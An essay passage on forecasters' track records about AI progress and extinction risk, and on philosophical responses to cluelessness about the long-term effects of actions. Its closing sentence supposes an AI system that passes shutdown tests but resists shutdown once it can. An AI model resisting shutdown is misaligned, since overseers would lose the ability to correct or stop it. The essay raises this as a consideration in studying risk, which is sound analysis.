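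From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, asked superforecasters about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom specialised in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

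After months of argument, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The discussion had barely narrowed the gap, which puzzled the organisers because both groups had good reasons to listen to each other.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems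 performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

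Both groups could have known that forecasters tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted progress on MATH and MMLU and guessed much too low. They guessed too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but experts underestimated progress even more, so the experts' lead in the table may not last.

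The experts' lead on AI is also less impressive given their forecasts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps AI experts understood their field better, or perhaps people who devote their careers to a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to progress fast enough to make optimistic forecasts more accurate.

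Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change does well on such questions for the same reason Alexander's security guard was nearly always right.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The small number of questions may partly explain this. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate forecasters tended to share a view of the risk, not that the view was right, because nobody knows the true risk.

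Someone might still use the AI results to decide how much to trust each group. If she trusted them equally at first, her estimate of extinction from AI would be the average of theirs, 1.7%. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes in the table, so they are closer to a single test than to four separate ones. Counted as a single test, they favour the experts by perhaps 2.5 to one, and weighting the groups by that ratio raises her estimate to about 2.3%. Counted as four separate tests, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one, which would raise it to almost 3%. Both figures assume that whoever is better at predicting test scores is also better at predicting extinction.

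That assumption may be wrong, because an estimate of extinction from AI combines the chance that people build dangerously powerful AI with the chance that it then kills everyone, and test scores are mainly evidence about the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. If recent progress convinces her that it is certain to exist by then, her estimate rises to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. To go higher, she would have to think that faster progress makes the AI more dangerous, perhaps because people would have less time to prepare.

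More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate about how fast AI arrives, but that will be little evidence of how likely AI is to kill everyone.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

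It is hard to know how accurate forecasts are over decades because few old forecasts can be scored. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser found that most were too vague to check or gave no degree of confidence. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but we can't say how good the forecast was without knowing how confident the forecaster was.

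The best exception comes from forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked small groups, 13 people the first time and 34 the second, which countries would openly become nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The second group also forecast which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers after the last came due in 2022. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, experts on nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The experts also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

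People can sometimes forecast political events 25 years ahead, and knowing the subject sometimes helps. A plausible reason it helped more with nuclear proliferation than with border changes is that a country needs years to build a bomb and leaves signs that a specialist can read, whereas borders often move after a sudden war or collapse. But the proliferation results depend on just three countries that changed status, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and they describe the questions as easy ones from a placid period.

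In 1997 they also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The experts have scored better so far than the other group because they gave lower chances to a nuclear war that didn't happen. Someone who had answered zero would have scored better still. If a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the experts would have scored worse than the other group. The two groups nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing which group has been more accurate doesn't help us estimate the risk.

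Part of this agreement may come from a mistake about how risks add up. The experts' risk of 11% every 25 years amounts to 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The other forecasters' 18% amounts to 55%, but they gave 42%. The experts' figures are therefore more consistent, though that doesn't show that their 11% was right.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The logarithmic score severely penalizes forecasters for giving a tiny chance to something that then happens. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance loses 6.9 points, and one who gave it 1% loses 4.6. That would give forecasters a good reason to be careful with small probabilities of nuclear war. It works less well for extinction, because no one would be alive afterward to score the forecasts.

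### Whether to defer

Some people who work on AI conclude that superforecasters' opinions about its risks should hardly influence anyone. They would defer to a mathematician about a theorem, because mathematicians who get theorems wrong are quickly found out, but superforecasters haven't been selected in a similar way for being right about AI. In the AI forecasts that can be checked, superforecasters have tended to underestimate progress. A former employee of a forecasting platform reported that many forecasters there knew almost nothing of the arguments that AI is dangerous. That may be true of those forecasters, but it doesn't explain the 0.38% estimate well, because the people who gave it had spent months arguing with experts.

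Others reply that the danger from AI depends on engineering, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. They would start from the superforecasters' estimate and adjust it as evidence comes in. They also warn that people who can't find a proven expert are too quick to give more weight to their own opinion. This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects the superforecasters' 0.38% for lack of a relevant record and then substitutes their own number, which has no such record either. But it doesn't justify starting from the superforecasters' number instead of the experts'.

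Forecasters now have a track record on how fast AI will improve, and it favours combining their forecasts over picking one forecaster to trust. The median of all the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is no such record on whether powerful AI would cause extinction, so we have to compare people's reasons. One common reason for a low estimate is that new technologies have never caused human extinction. A critic of the superforecasters replies that AI is more like the arrival of a new species than a new technology. The two sides are choosing different reference classes, and success at forecasting referendums and staff changes is not evidence about which class AI belongs to.

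## Acting on weak evidence from the past

Forecasters earn their records on questions about things people already understand fairly well. A closer match for existential risk would be the record of people who did well despite having little idea what would matter. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, looked for such a record by imagining an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible, in the year 1800. This man could not have foreseen antibiotics, nuclear weapons or computers. But he might have guessed that he should promote world peace, wisdom, philosophical reflection and institutions that reward cooperation. Tomasik thinks that promoting these may have been close to the best thing the man could have done, and that it may be among the best options today.

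DiGiovanni formally states this kind of argument and calls it meta-extrapolation. We start with a class of past problems in which people were unaware of much that mattered to their goals. We sort the strategies they used into categories and work out how well each category served those goals on average. If one of today's options resembles a category with a high average and its rival resembles one with a low average, we should expect the first option to do more impartial good. The impartial good is the total value of an action's consequences for everyone affected, however distant.

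This use of history is more careful than most, because the past cases were chosen for the feature that makes the new problem hard. But it still depends on the mechanism premise, which DiGiovanni doubts. We can explain why peace and reflection helped people after 1800. They worked through trade, politics and ordinary human needs, and there was little chance for anything stranger to decide the outcome over two centuries on one planet. The impartial good, however, may depend on how machines more capable than people settle other planets, or on civilisations we have never met, and nobody has observed what effects peace and reflection have in those settings.

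Even over those two centuries, how good the results look depends on whose welfare is counted. Peace and stability also allowed factory farming to grow, and some dictators drew on ambitious philosophical ideas about a perfect society. DiGiovanni treats farm animals as the telling exception. Their welfare depends on different causes from ours, so what improved human lives did not improve theirs.

How well philosophical reflection has worked also depends on which past goals we compare with our own. It did well if the goal was human welfare, but modern philosophy was a disaster if the goal was to save immortal souls. Our goal, the impartial good, resembles human welfare in being about lives in this world and resembles saving souls in how much is at stake. It is hard to say which resemblance should count for more.

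Hindsight can also make past altruists look better at choosing causes than they were. The reformer William Wilberforce wrote in his diary that he had two great objects, ending the slave trade and reforming the nation's manners. Few people now would consider them equally important. If we judge the altruists of 1800 only by the causes that aged well, we make the same mistake as someone who judges people's skill at tossing coins by the best of 1,024 tossers.

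### Considerations that reversed the verdict

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving great weight to the far future, imagine people in the Middle Ages with the same concern. These medieval longtermists would probably not have thought of the benefits of science. They might have worked to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. Today's longtermists may be overlooking something just as important.

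DiGiovanni adds more recent cases. Warning people about the dangers of AI looked clearly good, but it may have helped inspire the founding of AI companies. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent may lead them to eat smaller animals instead, and more animals may suffer because it takes many chickens to replace the meat from one pig. Altruists have also kept discovering larger groups to worry about. Some began with the global poor, then moved on to farm animals, the far more numerous wild animals, and then everyone who might live in the future.

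We can work out what such a history implies. Suppose that each new consideration reverses our verdict with probability f, independently of the others, and that m more of them are still to come. Today's verdict will agree with the final one if the number of reversals is even, and the chance of that is

(1 + (1 − 2f)^m)/2.

Suppose each new consideration has a probability f of reversing our verdict. If f is 0.3, the chance that today's verdict still holds is 70% after one more consideration, 58% after two and 50.5% after five. A history of reversals at that rate brings our verdict closer to a coin toss, but gives no reason to do the opposite of what now seems best. If f is 0.6, however, today's verdict has only a 40% chance of holding after the next consideration. Someone who can't tell whether f is above or below one half can't tell whether the verdict is better than a coin toss.

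This induction from reversed judgements is itself an argument from a track record. People remember the reversals and forget the judgements that held up, and nobody has counted both. Reversals may also become rarer as people find the important considerations, just as the Shuttle's engines failed less often once engineers had fixed the early faults. Greaves and MacAskill do not think the medieval example refutes their view. According to DiGiovanni's summary of their reply in *Cluelessness* (2026), being unaware of some consequences is like ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs.

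The two histories conflict less than they seem to, because the medieval longtermists backed one particular outcome, while Tomasik's altruist backed things that help people notice and correct their mistakes. If peace and reflection did well because they help people do this, we should ask whether people will still be able to correct their mistakes in the future we are worried about.

### What a small bonus is worth

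Someone could accept all these doubts and reply that weak evidence is better than none, so if success on Earth is even slight evidence about the impartial good, it should settle whether to trust the strategy. Whether it can depends on the reasons we already had for and against the strategy.

Suppose we are choosing between actions A and B, and there are two possible scenarios: one where A is better than B by 100 units of value, and one where it is worse by 100. An action's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the favourable scenario has probability p, A's expected advantage is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. If the evidence only narrows p to between 30% and 80%, A's expected advantage lies between −40 and +60. This is an imprecise expected value, a range used when the evidence doesn't support a single number.

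A also resembles strategies that did well in the past, and we decide that this is worth a bonus of 2. The range becomes −38 to +62, so we still can't tell whether A or B is better. But someone who insisted on a single number, and whose best guess had been −1, moves to +1 and switches from B to A.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the rule behind the first response. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution that the evidence leaves open. If neither action is better, and their expected values are not equal under every distribution, they are incomparable. A small bonus to one of two equally good actions would make it better, but two incomparable actions can remain incomparable after either one gets a small bonus. Two actions can be comparable even when their ranges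 of expected value overlap. If A's expected value is between 10 and 110 and B's is between 5 and 105, but A's is 5 higher under every distribution, then A is better.

People who use ranges can still learn from strong evidence. If A's record were more than two and a third times as likely in the favourable scenario as in the other, the lowest value of p would rise from 30% to above 50%, and A would be better across the whole range. But a record from a different kind of problem is rarely that informative. We may not even be sure that it counts in A's favour, since whatever made the strategy work before might now make it do harm. If the record could be worth anything from −3 to +7, including it widens the range to between −43 and +67.

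### Three premises

Ranges like these support DiGiovanni's much stronger conclusion that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. His 2026 summary breaks the argument into three premises:

- The normative premise is that to prefer A on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that we would give A the higher expected value if we could reason perfectly about all the consequences.
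- The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason either way, and we should not force ourselves to produce a precise number or even a best guess.
- The empirical premise is that our picture really is that coarse, for every pair of actions.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site, ran an essay competition for critics of the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 entries and did not significantly change the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Clifton. But the essays, many listed on the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) page, make it easier to see what someone has to deny to act on weak evidence.

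### Going with the best guess

One response is to pick the number that seems most reasonable and act on it. Nate Soares defends this with a story about a player forced at gunpoint to name a precise minute. The player may feel that any answer is arbitrary, but his best choice is still the minute he finds most likely. Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman add that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice.

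DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose does not create a reason for one choice over another. To say that some decisions are better in practice, we need a way to score them. If we score them by their average results on past problems, we assume that those problems are a fair guide to the new one, which is the point in dispute. Precise guessers have done well where people could check their guesses, as in forecasting.

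In his entry, Michael Dickens mainly rejects the conceptual premise. He argues that unawareness affects everyone, even someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich. We cannot list the dangers we have not thought of, so we cannot say that there are fewer of them at lunch than in the far future. He thinks that if we can still eat lunch, we can also act on a best guess about the future. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the mechanisms behind everyday decisions and have a long record of success with them. Dickens accepts that the evidence about the future is weaker but sees no point at which it becomes too weak to use.

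DiGiovanni and Dickens also disagree about small pieces of evidence. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause would reduce existential risk and then learns that the letter has reached 40,000 signatures. He thinks this person should still have no idea. Dickens thinks the person has learned something, at least if they had expected fewer signatures.

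In Dickens's own example, Alice has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. She then takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to him. He infers that the left pile is probably still heavier, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the larger pile. A commenter objected that the pebble is real evidence about the piles, and suggested replacing it with a light wind that blows some dust from one pile to the other. The wind matters only if everything else we know about the piles balances exactly.

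The pebble is evidence because we have some idea of how Alice chose it. A track record from a different kind of problem is more like a pebble that she might have drawn at random or might have picked to mislead us. Dickens could still be right to act on his guess, but his example does not show that every piece of evidence, however weak, must shift that guess in a definite direction.

### Following good procedures

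David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen proposed in 2020 that people facing this kind of ignorance should use heuristics instead of estimating every consequence. On this approach, we judge the procedure a person follows, and a simple procedure may serve a limited mind better than a complicated one. One reason is overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable parts matches the quirks of past data and then predicts badly. DiGiovanni counts their proposal as denying the normative premise.

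Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a related method, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). The alternative, sequence thinking, puts everything into a single model and accepts whatever follows. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death in hope of revival. Hanson multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions, each between 50% and 80%. The chance that all ten hold is 11% if each has a probability of 80%, and 0.1% if each has a probability of 50%. If one condition really has a chance of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left one out, the answer is badly wrong.

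Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any that is very uncertain. Suppose one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help people settle in space. The space charity does far more good according to a speculative calculation, but expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the track record of similar charities all favour the vaccine charity. A cluster thinker gives the calculation the same small weight whether it favours the space charity by ten times or by 100,000 times, and chooses the vaccine charity.

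The track record is only one of several perspectives here, so being wrong about it is less dangerous. Karnofsky also expects that nobody has thought of most of a donation's effects. He believes that expert opinion and common-sense morality often point towards the good effects, even when no one can say why. Someone who is drunk and has just found a brilliant argument for jumping off a roof should trust the ordinary rule against it.

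To explain why these perspectives should point the right way about the far future, Karnofsky appeals partly to successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics, which combine several models and don't let one dominate. But their track record also comes from familiar problems. DiGiovanni objects that even after we have given the most weight to the least mistaken model, we still need a reason to trust what it recommends. Karnofsky concedes that good predictions in "radically unfamiliar contexts" require a deep understanding of causes, and that sequence thinking is better at producing it.

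The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to follow simple rules that does not depend on the rules' past success. Every extra step in an argument is another chance to be wrong, so the direct effects of an action are the most likely. DiGiovanni replies that distant effects may matter more in total even if each one is unlikely. Suppose each event has an even chance of causing each of three further events. The expected number of effects is then 1.5 at the first step, 2.25 at the second and about 58 at the tenth. If each event could cause only one further event, again with an even chance, the expected number at the tenth step would be about a thousandth. Christiano's argument works if chains of effects die out in this way, or if the distant good and bad effects cancel.

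Toby Crisford's competition entry offers another way to keep speculative effects small. He suggests starting with the assumption that any decision probably makes only a modest difference, about as large as the range of good and bad in one person's life. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, we then multiply any estimate of the difference by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of our starting belief and E is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose V is 1. If a speculative argument gives an estimate of 1,000 with a typical error of 1,000, E is a million and the estimate shifts our belief by only 0.001. A good trial that finds a benefit of 1, with a typical error of 0.5, shifts it by 0.8.

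However, if we start by assuming that decisions typically make a difference of 1,000, the speculative argument changes our estimate by 500. The result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, and someone who thinks we live at a turning point in history will not share the modest one. Crisford rejects the normative premise and replies that no starting belief is uniquely correct, so an altruist can reasonably choose one that makes it possible to learn and act. That may be a sensible policy, much like Reichenbach's defence of induction, but it gives no reason to think the modest assumption is true.

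### Suspending judgement

DiGiovanni advises accepting that we can't compare our actions by the impartial good and choosing on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion and care for the people we love, which never depended on knowing what happens to the whole universe. He denies that this makes nothing matter, or that we may as well act as if he were wrong, because what we should do then depends on where his argument fails. If we can ignore effects we can't weigh, we should perhaps focus on helping people now, but if we can form best guesses about everything, we should take even the strangest considerations into account.

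He thinks the range of expected effects runs from negative to positive even when an action looks promising. Suppose a safety project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by hostile AI to one run by kind people, and one point from hostile AI to cruel people. The kind future is 5 to 100 units better than the AI future, and the cruel future is 10 to 100 units worse than the AI future. The project's expected effect then ranges from 0.1 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5 to 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 10 = +9.9.

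Many people will find the conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises. Mogensen and the philosopher Richard Chappell have both argued that some actions are obviously better than others, so an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that we can't see directly whether an action's total consequences are better. We have to weigh them, and an intuition about the total is only as reliable as our understanding of the individual consequences. That is a fair reply to an intuition about the whole future, but it doesn't identify which of the three premises an unpersuaded reader should find more certain than the intuition.

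In the winning essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley mostly disputes the step from the premises to the conclusion, but also questions the normative premise. Suppose there are two scenarios and we have no idea how likely each is. Action A is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second, B is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 4 in both. Whatever the probabilities, either A or B has an expected value of at least 5, so C is never the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 in both scenarios, so it beats C whatever the probabilities, and an impartial altruist can justifiably prefer it.

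If this works, DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong, because we can sometimes rule out an option on impartial grounds. Thornley also suggests choosing an action that is uniquely best under some distribution, and our best guesses may help us find one. One judge replied that this is very thin support. Staying at a relatively careful AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another. Thornley's rule lets us choose A over B because A has the better track record, but we still can't conclude from that record that A is better.

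Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to the all-or-nothing rule in the conceptual premise because two actions can become incomparable if a single distribution ranks them differently from thousands of others. He proposed using degrees of preference. One example he gave was to divide the gap between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by half the sum of their widths. If B is certain to be worth 0 and A is worth between −40 and +60, the gap is 10 and half of A's width is 50, so A is better to degree 0.2. The bonus of 2 for the weak record raises this to 0.24, so the record does affect the comparison.

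However, the measure is sensitive to where the range ends. If the bottom of the range were −70 instead of −40, the middle would be −5 and the degree would be −0.08, which favours B. One of the judges doubted that we could ever fix the ends precisely enough to use such a measure. When we have made up the endpoints, the error in either of them is larger than a bonus of 2.

### Leaving some effects out

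Clifton has explored bracketing, a way to act on nearby effects without claiming that distant ones cancel out. Suppose a donation for mosquito nets will save lives soon, but we have no idea how it will affect the rest of history. The saved lives are a reason to donate, and Clifton suggests that the unknown effects give us no reason either way, so on balance we have a reason to donate. Bracketing denies the normative premise, because it recommends donating even though we have no grounds for expecting the total consequences to be better.

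The main objection to bracketing is that we can divide the effects differently. We could say with equal confidence that the donation makes some enormous happy future slightly less likely, perhaps by raising existential risk along one particular path, and that we are clueless about everything else. Bracketing would then imply that we should not donate, so its defenders need a reason to prefer one division over another.

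The other second-place essay, by an author writing as Impartial Partially, proposed dividing effects by person. We ask whether an action is better or worse for each individual, and ignore everyone for whom we can't tell. This can mean rejecting an action that is certain to raise the total. Suppose A takes 1 unit from Anna, gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, and takes 5 from the other, and we have no idea which of them gains. We can't tell whether A is better or worse for Ben, or for Cal, so only Anna's loss counts and we should reject A. But Ben and Cal together gain 5 either way, so A raises the total by 4. The essay defends the proposal on the grounds that moral reasons come from individual people, and that Anna has a complaint against A while nobody has a clear complaint against rejecting it.

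DiGiovanni found this version more convincing than he had before, but doubted that people could use it to decide what to do. Saving a life today changes who will live in the far future, and seems good for some of those people and bad for others. Once we count their interests too, it is again unclear whether the good outweighs the bad.

In her entry, Avril Shakira tries to avoid totals altogether and argues against the half of the conceptual premise that rules out best guesses. Someone choosing between a well-tested malaria charity and an untested one finds a good reason for the tested charity, looks for an equally good reason on the other side, and doesn't find one. She can do this without summing up the history of the universe. Shakira argues that reasons we haven't identified should make us less confident but shouldn't stop us from choosing, just as the chance of an unknown astronomical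 disaster doesn't stop us from expecting the sun to rise.

The comparison with the sunrise leaves out how thoroughly we have looked for reasons to expect a change. Astronomers understand the solar system well enough that they would probably know about anything likely to stop the sunrise. When people think about the far future, their interests, reading and communities influence which reasons they think of. The people who gathered death caps had also found no reason to think the mushrooms were different. Comparing the reasons we have found is a good method when we would probably have found the important ones.

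### Keeping mistakes correctable

If we can't tell which action is best, we might prefer one that lets us change course later. This has an advantage over the other responses because it can give a clear answer even when the expected values are imprecise. Suppose A now means building something permanent, which will be worth +100 or −100 compared with not building it. As before, the chance that it will be good is between 30% and 80%. We could also spend 5 units on a study that will reveal which it is, and build only if the result is good.

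| Chance that building is good | Build now | Never build | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −40 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 80% | 60 | 0 | 75 |

Studying first is best in every row, so we don't need to know the probability or decide how much a track record is worth. Studying first is also the right choice under DiGiovanni's rule, which did not settle whether to build now or never build.

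The case for studying first depends on learning the answer in time. If we do not build when the study fails, the study must have more than an 81% chance of success to beat building now across the whole range. A trial of a new medicine may well meet that threshold, but no study of a new law's effect on the next thousand years comes close.

Waiting can also have side effects. DiGiovanni considers people who save their money until they understand the future better. Others may copy them and fail to support something urgent that would have done a lot of good. If the side effects of the study above could be worth anything between −30 and +30, the study would no longer be better than building now in every case, because its smallest lead was only 15. He therefore treats saving and research as possible exceptions to his conclusion that still need to be argued for, and he suspects that they are not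 exceptions.

In his entry, Marc Moffett gives a reason to think that some actions, such as educating people, help them correct mistakes in a wide range of futures. People who can read can learn more, notice errors and change what they do. Bad people can use knowledge too, but Moffett argues that nearly everyone has reasons to prevent severe harms, while nobody has a similar reason to get rid of benefits just because they are benefits. He uses this to question the empirical premise for such actions, but his main target is the normative premise. An altruist could toss a coin to choose between two exactly equal charities and still be acting altruistically, so he thinks she can also toss a coin when her knowledge of the consequences runs out.

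The argument about education rests on how education works, which makes it better evidence about an unfamiliar future than the past success of educated societies. It also explains why Tomasik's altruist might have been right to promote reflection. But it assumes that people who notice a mistake will be able and willing to correct it. A war that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, and a government that can never lose power might notice its mistakes and choose not to correct them. Preventing extinction preserves the chance to do better later, but also the chance that someone will make the future permanently bad.

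People can sometimes check in advance whether they could correct a particular mistake. A company can test whether it can shut down a system before relying on it, and a government can write an expiry date into a law. These checks give evidence about the new problem itself, so people don't have to assume that it resembles the old ones. The checks can still fail, since a system that shuts down when asked during a test may not do so once it can resist.
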